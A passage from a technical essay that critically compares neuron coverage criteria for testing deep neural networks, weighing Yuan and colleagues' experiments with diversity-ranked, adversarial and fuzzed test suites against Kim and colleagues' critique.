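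The drawback, as they point out, is that many suites become incomparable. P scored higher than Q on the second layer and lower on the first, so neither is better overall. A deep network has dozens of layers, and one disagreement between layers leaves a pair unranked. Coverage tools for ordinary software avoid this because they count the same thing in every file, so a total over all files is still meaningful.

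### A score that never falls

Kim and colleagues think that a continuous criterion could be monotone and independent of test order, perhaps by measuring volume, though it might be expensive and would have no natural percentage. A small change to the determinant is enough to show that they are right. Choose a fixed centre, such as the layer's average activation vector on the training data, and let $z$ be the difference between a test input's activation vector and that centre. For a suite $T$, define

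$$C(T)=\log\det(A_T),\qquad A_T=I+\sum_{x\in T}z_xz_x^{\mathsf T},$$

where $I$ is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The order of the tests makes no difference, because the order of the terms in a sum makes none. The score is not stuck at 0 for small suites, because $I$ gives every direction some width to begin with.

Monotonicity follows from the matrix determinant lemma, a standard identity for what happens to a determinant when someone adds a term of the form $zz^{\mathsf T}$:

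$$\det(A+zz^{\mathsf T})=\det(A)\,(1+z^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}z).$$

A new test therefore raises $C$ by $\log(1+z^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}z)$. The matrix $A$ has only positive eigenvalues, so $z^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}z$ is never negative and $C$ never decreases. With the centre at 0, the inputs at ±10 score log 201 ≈ 5.30, and adding those at ±5 raises this to log 251 ≈ 5.53, in any order. This result depends on the fixed centre, whereas NLC measures distances from the suite's own mean, which moves whenever a test is added.

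The term $z^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}z$ is large when earlier tests have hardly explored the direction of the new input and small when they have explored it well. With the centre at (1, 1), the suite that reaches all four corners scores log 25 ≈ 3.22 and the one that reaches two corners twice scores log 9 ≈ 2.20. A tester would probably want this ranking.

Duplicates also raise the score. A thousand copies of an input whose $z$ has length 1 score log 1,001 ≈ 6.91, about the same as ten inputs with mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, which score 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.93. Removing exact duplicates would not solve this, because slightly noisy copies would remain, and the score has no maximum, so suites would still need to be the same size for a fair comparison.

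The ones in $I$ are also a hidden setting, because they fix what counts as a large activation. If a layer's activations are all far below 1, $C$ is close to the sum of squared distances from the centre, which is hardly affected by correlations. If they are far above 1, $C$ behaves more like a volume. Rescaling a ReLU layer can move $C$ from one case to the other, so a tester would first have to normalise the activations or choose a scale.

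Kim and colleagues end this part of their critique by asking whether a criterion can be continuous and free of hyperparameters without a discrete set of regions to cover. One simple criterion that meets these conditions is the share of each neuron's training range that lies between its lowest and highest outputs on the test suite, averaged over neurons. This average is continuous, has no hyperparameters, never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on test order and has a maximum of 100%. But two inputs can bring a neuron to 100%, and the average doesn't depend on which neurons vary together or on where the activations are dense. The formal properties that NLC lacks are therefore easy to obtain without the ones that Yuan and colleagues wanted, but nobody in this exchange has proposed a criterion with both.

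## Experiments on test suites ranked by diversity in advance

A criterion with formal defects could still rank test suites sensibly in practice. The correlation studies were a weak test of this because they compared random suites and did not include NLC. Yuan and colleagues instead built suites that differed greatly, ranked them by diversity in advance, and checked whether each criterion scored them in the same order.

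They ranked the suites because they saw no way to measure diversity directly. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can say that a suite covers 70% of all diversity, and different criteria use different scales. But if suite A is clearly more diverse than suite B, a good criterion should give A the higher score on any scale. They fixed the order in advance and call it the ground truth.

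### Noisy copies of 100 images

For image classifiers, Yuan's team ranked the real test set as the most diverse suite. To make a less diverse suite of the same size (×1), they picked 100 test images at random and copied them with random noise, limited to ±0.1 so that the pictures still looked the same. On CIFAR-10, this gives 10,000 images, or about 100 copies of each original. They made another suite (×10) in the same way but ten times as large, and ranked it between the other two. Noise doesn't work on words, so for text they shuffled the words of 100 samples.

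They tested ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The text network was an LSTM, a type that processes words in sequence, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. Each score is the increase in coverage over what the training data had already reached. These are the increases for NLC:

| Network and data | Real test set | Noisy ×10 | Noisy ×1 |
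|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 403.95 | 0.004 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 6,006.38 | 113.37 | 11.00 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 20,327.50 | 413.50 | 49.50 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 10,693.50 | 757.25 | 86.25 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 1,279.81 | 132.99 | 11.01 |

NLC matches the expected order every time, while the neuron-count criteria never do and usually give their highest score to the ×10 set. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, for example, TKNP with k = 1 rose by 9,995 patterns for the real set, 80,561 for the ×10 set and 9,586 for the ×1 set. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier criteria respond to the number of inputs rather than their diversity.

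That description fits TKNP but not KMNC. With k = 100 on the same network, KMNC rose by 8.52 percentage points for the real set, 26.96 for the ×1 set and 28.37 for the ×10 set. The noisy suite of the same size as the real one therefore raised KMNC about three times as much, while ten times as many noisy copies added only 1.41 points more. KMNC seems to respond to the noise itself, which may matter to testers concerned about poor cameras. The noise pushed neurons into sections of their ranges that 50,000 training images had left empty.

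Starting from the training data's coverage also puts NC at a disadvantage. On ResNet50, the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring NC to 100% at a threshold of 0.2, so no test suite can raise it further. Scoring each suite by itself would have left more room for NC to differ between suites.

### Comparing suites of equal size

The expected order is poorly justified in ranking the ×10 set above the ×1 set. Yuan and colleagues point out that the real set contains thousands of different, meaningful samples, whereas both noisy sets come from only 100. That is a reason to put the real set first, but not to put one noisy set above the other. The noisy sets differ mainly in size, and the researchers criticize other criteria for rewarding size.

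NLC's scores for the noisy sets also seem to reflect the number of images. Judging by the pattern counts, the ImageNet suites seem to have had about 5,000, 50,000 and 5,000 images. According to the update formula, adding 50,000 images to a million training images should move the covariance matrix nine to ten times as far as adding 5,000 similar ones. The ×10 score is 10.3, 8.4 and 8.8 times the ×1 score on the three networks.

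Comparing the real set with the ×1 set avoids this problem because the two are the same size. The table below shows how many times each criterion ranked the real set higher, and how many times it matched the full order, in the scores Yuan's team published. Most criteria have 21 results, from three settings for each of seven network-dataset pairs. NLC has only seven results because it has no settings.

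| Criterion | Real set above ×1 | Full order |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| KMNC | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| TKNC | 13 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 7 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Cluster coverage | 18 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| NLC | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

NLC still does best, but cluster coverage is much closer to it than the results for the full order suggest. Cluster coverage matches the full order in four cases, all on ImageNet and three of them with VGG16. When it fails, the reason is usually only that the ×10 set produces more clusters, which is hard to call a mistake if noise does move activations to new places.

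Surprise coverage did worse. Yuan and colleagues explain that inputs can be unlike the training data without being varied. Noisy copies, for example, can be very unusual but still similar to each other. The version based on distances to training inputs ranked all the suites in the expected order only on IMDB, with scores of 25, 24 and 18. It needed more than 12 hours to score one ImageNet suite, so they left it out of the ImageNet experiments. They also left out the Mahalanobis version, which stores a covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

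#### Sensitivity to settings

The older criteria depend heavily on their parameter settings. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, NC at a threshold of 0.25 rose by about 0.03 points for all three suites, so it could not distinguish them. TKNP with k = 10 had the opposite problem, since every input produced a new pattern and the score equalled the number of inputs.

For cluster coverage, a distance of 10 works for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it makes nearly every input its own cluster, so Yuan and colleagues multiplied their distances by 100. The ranking still depended on the distance. With MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the ×10 set had almost nine times as many clusters as the real set at a distance of 1,000 (43,613 against 4,947), but about a ninth as many at 5,000 (531 against 4,943). A tester who didn't already know the right order couldn't tell which result to trust. Not needing to choose a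 distance is probably NLC's most practical advantage in these experiments.

### Fewer images or fewer classes

Yuan and colleagues tested BigGAN, an image generator that takes random numbers and a class label and produces an image of that class. The random numbers always come from the same bell-curve distribution, so the researchers argue that the labels mostly determine how the network behaves. They started with 32,000 inputs spread evenly over all classes and made smaller suites by keeping either fewer inputs per class or fewer classes. This table lists the suites for BigGAN on CIFAR-10 in their expected order of diversity, with TKNP at k = 1 and cluster coverage at a distance of 50.

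| Suite | Inputs | Classes | NLC | TKNP | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32,000 | 10 | 1,051.63 | 31,415 | 347 |
| Half the inputs per class | 16,000 | 10 | 776.29 | 15,843 | 302 |
| A tenth of the inputs per class | 3,200 | 10 | 653.62 | 3,193 | 175 |
| Half the classes | 16,000 | 5 | 280.67 | 15,779 | 232 |
| A tenth of the classes | 3,200 | 1 | 178.92 | 3,134 | 89 |

Only NLC matches the whole diversity ranking, here and on ImageNet, where its scores fall from 3,596.89 to 1,462.11. Most of the other criteria fail to match it because they score the suite with half the classes above the one with a tenth of the inputs per class. When two suites are the same size, cluster coverage and TKNC score the one with more classes higher, on both datasets and at every setting.

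So the result depends on whether 3,200 images of ten classes are more diverse than 16,000 images of five. They probably are for someone who wants to know whether the generator can draw every class, but someone checking whether it draws dogs in many poses might prefer the larger suite. On ImageNet, the smaller suite has only about three images per class.

The NLC column is also odd. Random halves of a large sample have almost the same covariance matrix as the whole, so by the formula the first three suites should score about the same. Instead, NLC falls by 26% when the inputs are halved and by 38% when only a tenth remain. The most likely cause is the increase-only rule, which has more chances to pick out extreme inputs in a larger suite. If so, NLC measures quantity here too, and this helps it match the expected order.

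### From agreement to correlation

Yuan and colleagues write that NLC is "significantly correlated with the diversity of a test suite", but they did not measure diversity or report a correlation coefficient. Their evidence is that NLC ranked the test suites in the order fixed in advance, in seven cases with three suites and two cases with five.

Nine matches out of nine are very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the overlap between the cases. A criterion that produced random scores would match an order of three suites one time in six and an order of five one time in 120. But these suites differ so much that the agreement is only weak evidence that NLC can distinguish the more similar suites a tester might actually have to choose between.

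The real set also differs from the noisy sets in having no added noise, so a score that simply fell when images were noisy would rank it first without responding to variety. The researchers could have separated the effects of noise and variety by adding the same noise to suites of 10,000 images made from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 different originals. Testing more numbers of originals would also have given them enough suites to compute a correlation. Ren and colleagues later tested diversity on language models, where the criteria responded as expected to distribution diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and to class balance in 30.

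The size of the gap is also puzzling. One hundred random images have, on average, 99% of the variance of the set they come from, and mild noise should barely change that. Yet on VGG16 with CIFAR-10, the real set raised NLC by 403.95 and the ×1 set did not raise it at all. Perhaps a few real images produce extreme activations and the random hundred missed them. If so, NLC would be detecting rare outliers, which is useful but different from measuring overall variety. However, the standard errors that Kim and colleagues report imply an average NLC of only about 2.8 for the same architecture and test images. The two set-ups must differ somewhere, so the 403.95 needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

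The ranked suites also omit the case in which NLC's formula is most likely to go wrong. Spread is greatest when inputs form two tight groups far apart, so the natural stress test would be a suite of 5,000 near-copies of one image and 5,000 of another, with the two images chosen to produce very different activations. If that suite scored higher than the real test set, the result would cast doubt on the claim about diversity. Nobody in this exchange has run this test.

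### Diversity according to whom?

Kim and colleagues object to ranking test suites by diversity in advance, because the ranking depends on which kind of diversity a tester has in mind. They argue that noisy copies that look the same to a person may be new and varied inputs for the network, so the set of real inputs is not necessarily more diverse.

They also argue that coverage need not follow diversity even when the suites are ranked correctly by diversity, since a suite could contain many unusual inputs but few ordinary ones. This is a good reason not to call NC a bad coverage criterion for failing this test. The argument has little bearing on NLC, because Yuan's team say that a higher NLC indicates a more diverse suite, which is the claim being tested.

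#### Comparing activation histograms

To support their objection, Kim and colleagues compared suites by their spectra. A spectrum is a histogram of activation values, scaled so that the bars sum to 1. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses spectra to compare successive versions of a network and look for malicious changes. Here, Kim's team held the network fixed and compared the spectrum of each small suite with that of the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two histograms with bars $p_i$ and $q_i$, and $m_i=(p_i+q_i)/2$,

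$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 for identical histograms and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69.

They grouped the test images into 100 clusters by spectrum and took the image closest to the centre of each. They then made noisy copies of these images, as Yuan's team had, and did the same for images from a single cluster and for random images. They repeated the comparison on 20 retrained networks.

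| Suite | Divergence from the full test set |
|---|---|
| 100 images, one per cluster | 0.0000218 |
| Noisy copies of those 100 | 0.0000795 |
| Noisy copies of 100 random images | 0.0000587 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images from one cluster | 0.0114 |

The noisy copies of the chosen images are about 140 times closer to the full set than noisy copies of images from one cluster. Kim and colleagues conclude that noisy sets need not be less diverse than the real one. The random images have an even lower divergence, and they matter most here because Yuan's team also chose its images at random.

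But this measure is a poor guide to diversity. Pooling activations into a histogram discards which values occurred together, the information that layer-wise criteria were designed to capture. Suppose a layer of two neurons outputs (1, 3) for all four inputs of one suite, while another suite produces (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). In both suites, half the values are 1 and half are 3, so the divergence is 0, although the first suite has only one distinct layer output.

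A suite can also be close to the full set without being diverse. Suppose a test set has 90% cats and 10% dogs, and these shares are the bars of a histogram. A suite with only cats has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.036 from the full set, whereas a suite with equal numbers of each has a divergence of 0.102, so the cats-only suite would be better by this measure. Aghababaeyan and colleagues excluded this divergence from their candidate measures for a related reason. It compares one set with another and does not measure the variety within a set.

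The experiment also has a problem as a counterexample, because the full set has a divergence of 0 from itself, so the experiment could show at most a near tie. It does show that 100 random images with noise have a similar overall mix of activation values to 10,000 real images. This is a reason to doubt that the gap in diversity on CIFAR-10 is as large as NLC's scores suggest, but it doesn't reverse the order.

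#### Forty images for forty clusters

The other counterexample uses a method by Zohdinasab and colleagues that projects inputs into a space with fewer dimensions, clusters them, and measures how many clusters a suite reaches. The best number of clusters for the CIFAR-10 test set was 40. Kim and colleagues picked one image from each cluster, and by this measure those images were as diverse as the whole test set.

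This result was guaranteed, because any set divided into 40 clusters can be covered with 40 images. The number of clusters reached by 100 random images would be more relevant. If the clusters were all the same size, the expected number would be 40 × (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37, and it would be lower if some clusters were small. Yuan's ranking would then still place the real set above the ×1 set, but only by a few clusters. The ×10 and ×1 sets would be roughly tied unless the noise moved copies into new clusters.

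How convincing the ranking is therefore depends on the dataset. A hundred random CIFAR-10 images almost certainly include all ten categories, but a hundred ImageNet images leave out at least 900 of the 1,000. Few testers would accept noisy copies of those ImageNet images as equally diverse, whatever the histograms look like. The ranking is least clear for text, because shuffling words can turn "not good, just bad" into "not bad, just good". Some shuffled reviews may therefore differ in meaning, although most are probably nonsense.

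### Nested suites

Kim and colleagues propose building each suite by adding tests to the previous one, so that a larger suite finds every fault the smaller one does. This gives the ranking a firmer basis than a judgement about noisy copies. They would use these suites to measure sensitivity, meaning how much each criterion rises from a weaker suite to a stronger one. They also recommend checking the criteria against suites that differ in the faults they find.

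The proposal covers only monotone criteria, which excludes NLC in its basic form. But any monotone criterion matches the order automatically, as does a plain count of the inputs, so a match would be no evidence for a criterion. A large rise isn't necessarily good either, since a count of the inputs rises with every duplicate.

The fix, which the correlation studies also needed, is to extend one suite in two ways, adding the same number of tests each time, and compare how much the coverage scores rise. In this made-up example, a suite of two inputs grows to four, either by repeating its inputs or by adding new ones. The scores are for a layer of two neurons, with a threshold of 0 for NC, a distance of 1.5 for cluster coverage, and NLC computed in one batch.

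| Suite | Inputs | NC | Clusters | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (2, 0) | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus (0, 0), (2, 0) | 4 | 50% | 2 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus (0, 2), (2, 2) | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0.5 |

Both extensions double the number of inputs, but all three criteria rise only for the one that adds new behaviour. A realistic version would start with 1,000 photographs and add either 1,000 noisy copies of them or 1,000 new photographs. Researchers would not need to say in advance how diverse the noisy copies are, because a network's failures on the two extensions could show which one was worth adding.

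## Experiments with adversarial inputs and seeded faults

Yuan and colleagues also ranked test suites by the failures they cause. They reasoned that a good criterion should score a suite of adversarial examples higher than the ordinary test set, because the network misclassifies almost all of the adversarial examples, so the suite reveals more faults. "Fault" here means a misprediction that an attacker has forced.

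### Two attacks on three networks

The experiments used PGD and C&W to attack ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-10. Under both attacks, the networks misclassified more than 98% of the images, and the wrong predictions were spread evenly across the ten classes.

The table gives some of the scores, again as increases over the coverage the training data had reached. DSC is the distance-based version of surprise coverage. DSC and cluster coverage are counts, and NC, NBC and SNAC are in percentage points.

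| Network | Suite | NC | Clusters | NBC | SNAC | DSC | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Test set | 2.15 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 146 | 1.0 |
| ResNet50 | C&W | 0.90 | 5 | 3.94 | 2.73 | 336 | 2.4 |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 1.43 | 29 | 13.83 | 23.22 | 785 | 22.9 |
| VGG16 | Test set | 2.49 | 147 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 253 | 403.9 |
| VGG16 | C&W | 0.20 | 125 | 5.03 | 7.08 | 949 | 931.0 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 1.69 | 142 | 12.64 | 15.23 | 5,901 | 4,749.1 |
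| MobileNetV2 | Test set | 1.57 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 148 | 0.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | C&W | 0.02 | 13 | 1.77 | 1.62 | 452 | 0.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | PGD | 0.36 | 16 | 9.71 | 10.39 | 3,648 | 13.6 |

NLC, NBC, SNAC and DSC matched the expected order in all six comparisons. NC, KMNC, TKNC, TKNP and cluster coverage failed all six. LSC, the likelihood-based version, matched it for PGD on every network but scored 0 for every C&W suite, which Yuan's team attributed to infinite values in the calculation. Unlike in the diversity experiments, they tried only one setting for each older criterion, so some of the failures could be due to the setting.

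The suites also put the counting criteria at a disadvantage. Yuan's team made the adversarial examples from training images so that any increase in coverage would come from the attack rather than new content, since an altered photograph of a cat still shows the same cat. But a criterion that counts states has already counted those the training images reach, whereas test images can reach states it has not counted.

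KMNC did not rise for five of the six adversarial suites. Yuan and colleagues explain that attacks mostly push neurons outside their training ranges, and KMNC only counts activations inside those ranges. But on the same ResNet50, noisy copies of 100 images had raised KMNC by 27 points by reaching empty sections there, so it is unclear why the attacks would reach none of these sections.

#### How much of the lead is size?

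CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. At a 98% success rate, attacking the training images would yield about 49,000 adversarial examples per attack, nearly five times the size of the test set. By the update formula, 49,000 inputs should move the covariance matrix of the training data two to three times as far as 10,000 similar inputs would. The C&W suites scored 1.5 to 2.4 times as high as the test set on NLC, so their higher scores could be due entirely to their size. The PGD suites scored 12 to 23 times as high, far more than size can explain.

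Yuan's team then repeated the PGD comparison with examples made from the 10,000 test images. NLC was 8.60 for ResNet50, 1,584.4 for VGG16 and 10.43 for MobileNetV2, still well above the unaltered test set each time. The ResNet50 and VGG16 scores are 38% and 33% of those for the suites made from training images, about what the formula predicts for suites a fifth of the size. The new content in the test images explains little of the 8.60 on ResNet50, because the unaltered test set has the same content and scored only 1.0.

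The PGD result therefore holds up. C&W had no such follow-up, so it is still unknown whether NLC would rank a C&W suite above the test set at equal size.

### Perturbed images that keep their labels

NBC, SNAC and DSC had passed the first test too, but Yuan and colleagues suspected that these criteria respond to the perturbation itself, whether or not it causes an error. To check, they picked 1,000 test images at random and applied each attack in a way that left the network's answers unchanged. They expected this suite to score above 0, because its images vary in content, but below the full test set, which is ten times as large, because the perturbed images cause no new errors.

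| Network | Attack | NBC | SNAC | DSC | NLC | NLC of full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | PGD | 0 | 0 | 463 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| ResNet50 | C&W | 3.33 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 0 | 0 | 1,295 | 48.35 | 403.95 |
| VGG16 | C&W | 2.06 | 4.30 | 52 | 36.21 | 403.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | PGD | 0 | 0 | 427 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MobileNetV2 | C&W | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

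Only NLC met both conditions in all six cases. DSC met them once, for C&W on VGG16, and NBC and SNAC never did.

The result for DSC is damaging because, on ResNet50, 1,000 images that the attack had altered without changing any of the network's predictions scored 463, while the 10,000 ordinary test images scored 146. The result for NBC and SNAC is less informative because the test set itself scored 0 or almost 0 on these criteria on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, which left little or no room for a lower score.

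NLC had the opposite advantage. A thousand images added to 50,000 make up 2% of the data behind the matrix, and 10,000 make up 17%. A random tenth of the test set, with no perturbation at all, should therefore score about 12% as much as the whole. The six perturbed suites scored between 3% and 19%, so NLC's pass is roughly what one would expect if the perturbations had no effect on it. To fail, each perturbed image would have had to add more than eight times as much spread as an ordinary one. (This treats the suites as single batches. The increase-only rule could shift the figures somewhat.)

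Per image, the perturbed PGD suites contributed about as much to NLC as ordinary test images did, and up to 1.7 times as much on ResNet50. The PGD examples that did fool the networks contributed between 4 and 17 times as much as ordinary images, so NLC appears to respond to errors.

The strength of the attack probably differed too. If PGD fools a network on 98% of images, only about 200 of the 10,000 test images would keep their labels under the full-strength attack, so Yuan's team must have weakened the attack or stopped it early to get 1,000. The NBC scores fit this explanation, because successful PGD examples made from test images raised NBC by 2 to 12 points and label-preserving ones didn't raise it. A cleaner experiment would change every image by the same amount and compare those whose labels flipped with those whose labels didn't. On language models, Ren and colleagues found that erroneous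 texts added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones.

### Why PGD scores so much higher than C&W

PGD and C&W fooled the networks about equally often, but the PGD suite's NLC score was nearly 10 times the C&W suite's on ResNet50, 5 times on VGG16 and 15 times on MobileNetV2. NLC therefore did not track the number of failures in these suites.

The likely reason is that C&W searches for the smallest change that flips the label, while PGD keeps increasing the error after the label has flipped. PGD examples therefore tend to be confidently wrong, with activations far from their usual values. The example here uses a made-up network with two raw scores, for "cat" and "dog", and three test suites, each with two cat photographs and two dog photographs. NLC is computed for the layer of raw scores alone, in one batch.

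| Suite | Raw scores for the cats | Raw scores for the dogs | Errors | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 0 | 9 |
| Barely wrong | (2.9, 3.1) | (3.1, 2.9) | 4 | 0.01 |
| Confidently wrong | (0, 12) | (12, 0) | 4 | 36 |

The second and third suites contain the same four errors, but one scores far below the ordinary suite and the other far above it. The raw scores also matter a great deal in real networks, because the last layer supplies most of the total.

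Yuan and colleagues argue that adversarial examples drive neurons beyond the outputs seen in training, and that NLC rises because these outputs either add variance or land in sparse regions. SNAC counts such outputs, and PGD pushed 23% of ResNet50's neurons above their training maximum. So NLC and SNAC probably passed the first test for much the same reason.

A large activation variance, then, shows that the suite contains extreme activations. A tester who has labels already knows which inputs failed without NLC. For a tester without labels, a sudden rise in NLC could warn that someone is feeding the network crude attacks. It would be a poor warning of subtle attacks, as the second suite in the table suggests. NLC also fell when Ren's team added adversarial texts to a test set.

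### Many failures, little coverage

Kim and colleagues reject the expected order, arguing that coverage is not the same as fault detection and that a suite of edge cases may find many faults while covering little. The same can happen in ordinary software. For example, one test might crash a program of 200 statements after the tenth, finding a fault with 5% coverage, while a suite of routine tests might run 190 statements without an error, reaching 95% coverage but finding no faults.

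For neural networks, an extreme example is a test suite made of ten thousand copies of one adversarial image. Every test would fail, but the suite would not be thorough. NLC computed on the copies alone is correctly 0, although the reasoning behind the experiment implies that they should score higher than the ordinary test set.

Kim's team also worry that a criterion that rewards adversarial examples could lead testers to build suites made up of them. Such suites can miss failures on tricky but ordinary inputs that no attack would generate, so the team recommend a mixture of typical, boundary, unusual and adversarial inputs.

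If this argument is right, scoring the test set above the adversarial suites is not a flaw in NC and cluster coverage. They may still fail to track faults, though, and Kim and colleagues keep some connection between coverage and faults. They write that the main purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that a suite can detect all or most of the faults that might emerge in use. A tester needs to know whether raising coverage finds more faults, but Yuan's experiment starts with suites full of errors and checks whether their coverage is high. Every PGD suite could have a high NLC even if most suites with a high NLC contained few errors, for example because they consisted of unusually high-contrast photographs that the network handles well.

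They object to the control for a different reason. The perturbed images keep their labels, but the attack has moved them closer to the network's decision boundaries, where its answer changes. Developers often retrain a network on new data, which shifts the boundaries, and inputs near them are the first to change label. The perturbed images may therefore be more useful than the originals for detecting that retraining has made a network worse.

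### The 101 mutants

Kim's team used DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults imitating common developer mistakes, to generate 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network. The test set killed 44 of them, and a label-preserving perturbed version of the test set killed 46. The team takes this as a direct contradiction of the order that Yuan and colleagues had assumed.

Perturbed inputs may expose seeded faults more easily because the network is less confident about them. Suppose the original network gives a cat photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and the perturbed version 55%, and a seeded fault lowers both by ten percentage points. With only two labels, the faulty network still labels the photograph a cat at 80%, but it no longer labels the perturbed version a cat at 45%. Harmless retraining can also shift probabilities by a few points, so a fair rule for counting kills has to compare mutants with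 healthy copies trained in the same way.

The two perturbed sets may differ in size, however. Yuan's had 1,000 images, and they expected a lower score partly because the test set is ten times as large. Kim and colleagues say they perturbed "the original test set", which has 10,000 images, but they don't give the size of the perturbed set. If they perturbed all 10,000, they compared suites of equal size and so tested a different claim from the one they set out to refute. If they perturbed only 1,000, their result is much stronger than they suggest, because a tenth of the inputs did as well as the whole set.

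A difference of two mutants is also too small to show that either suite is better. Both suites faced the same 101 mutants, so only those that one suite killed and the other missed matter to the comparison. Kim and colleagues don't report how many there were. In the case most favourable to the perturbed set, it killed every mutant the test set did, plus two more. If the suites were equally good, either would be equally likely to kill each of those two mutants, and the same suite would kill both half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. It is higher if the suites disagreed on more mutants. For example, it is 0.77 if the perturbed set alone killed seven and the test set alone killed five.

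Yuan's team assumed that the perturbed suite is weaker, and the near tie casts doubt on that, at least for suites of equal size. The mutant results don't show that perturbation improves a suite, although Kim and colleagues interpret the two extra kills that way.

The mutant results count against the expected order, but they don't test NLC directly, because no NLC score is reported for either suite. A much lower NLC score for the perturbed set would have been evidence of a mismatch between the score and the number of mutants killed.

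### Ordinary errors and real defects

Kim and colleagues write that research on coverage has focused on adversarial examples, with little or no evaluation on other faults, such as ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. This is slightly too broad, since correlation studies have used natural inputs, but it is true of NLC. Neither Yuan's evaluation of suites nor Kim's critique tests whether NLC rises with ordinary mispredictions, killed mutants or developers' real mistakes.

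Success with adversarial examples can't replace those tests. DSC passed all six of Yuan's first comparisons, but when Aghababaeyan and colleagues correlated it with the number of fault clusters in suites of natural images, they found no consistent relationship across networks, datasets and suite sizes. NBC also passed all six, but its average correlation with the number of clusters was 0.06. At least two of the four criteria that distinguish adversarial suites therefore do badly on ordinary errors. NLC might do better because it measures something different, but the adversarial experiments give no particular reason to expect this.

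*NPC* (2022) introduced neuron path coverage, which identifies a critical decision path for each input, made up of the neurons in successive layers that contribute most to the answer. A new input raises coverage if it follows a different path, or a similar path with different activation values. The paper reports that the criterion could distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, and that it gave lower scores to sets whose predicted labels were heavily skewed.

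This is a better design than comparing random samples, whose error rates hardly differ. But neuron path coverage measures the route an input takes across layers, while NLC measures the spread within each layer, so the result doesn't carry over from one to the other. There is no direct comparison of the two, because Yuan and colleagues left neuron path coverage out of their experiments. They excluded it because it requires access to the network's weights and gradients, and because its method of tracing contributions works only on classifiers and similar networks.

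In their summary of how causality-aware coverage performed on natural, adversarial and backdoor inputs, Ji and colleagues do not report how many errors or defects higher coverage helped to find, and they do not mention mutants.

The backdoor inputs are the most relevant of the three because their hidden trigger exploits a defect in the network itself. The project's code repository, ZhenlanJi's *DL_CC*, includes a picture of the coverage pattern that such inputs produce on CIFAR-10. A distinctive pattern would suggest that the trigger activates connections that ordinary images don't. However, testers looking for a backdoor don't have the trigger. They would need to know whether test suites with higher coverage are more likely to contain an input close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, and experiments on inputs that already carry the trigger can't show that.

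Kim and colleagues note that researchers still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks, and suggest using planted faults in the meantime. Their 101 mutants would be enough for a first test of NLC. A researcher could draw several dozen suites of 1,000 images with widely differing NLC scores, count the mutants each suite kills, and correlate the scores with the kill counts. Repeating this with NC and cluster coverage on the same suites would show whether scoring whole layers predicts kills better than counting does.

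## Experiments in which coverage guides the generation of inputs

Coverage can also help testers build a suite, because a fuzzer can keep the mutated inputs that raise the score. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria by putting each one into a test generator and checking how well it leads to fault-revealing inputs. Yuan and colleagues had already done this for NLC and ten older criteria. Kim's team, who reject the ranked suites, call this fuzzing study "straightforward and properly-designed". The study gives NLC its most favourable result, but its baseline is flawed, and another group's re-run did not reproduce NLC's lead.

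### The fuzzing loop

The program starts with a pool of 1,000 images picked at random from the test set and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an image from the pool.
2. Apply a randomly chosen mutation. The program can change the contrast or brightness, shift, scale, rotate or blur the image, or repaint it in the style of another picture.
3. Check that the mutant is valid, which means that fewer than 20% of the pixels changed or that no pixel value changed by 102 or more (40% of the maximum, 255).
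4. Run the network on the mutant and check whether coverage rose.
5. If the mutant passes both checks, add it to the pool and return to step 1. If not, return to step 2, up to 50 times.

The program stops after 10,000 rounds or six hours, and each round adds at most one image to the output. The random-mutation baseline skips steps 3 and 4 and keeps the first mutant every time.

The time limit penalises slow criteria. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet50, computing NC took 2.3 seconds, NLC 4.4, cluster coverage 75.9 and TKNP 431.5. Distance-based surprise coverage was so slow that it produced only 31 outputs on ImageNet.

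### Faults, image quality and class spread

Yuan's team counted each output that the network misclassified as a fault. They measured how natural the outputs looked with two scores based on Inception, an image classifier separate from the network under test. The Inception Score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big),$$

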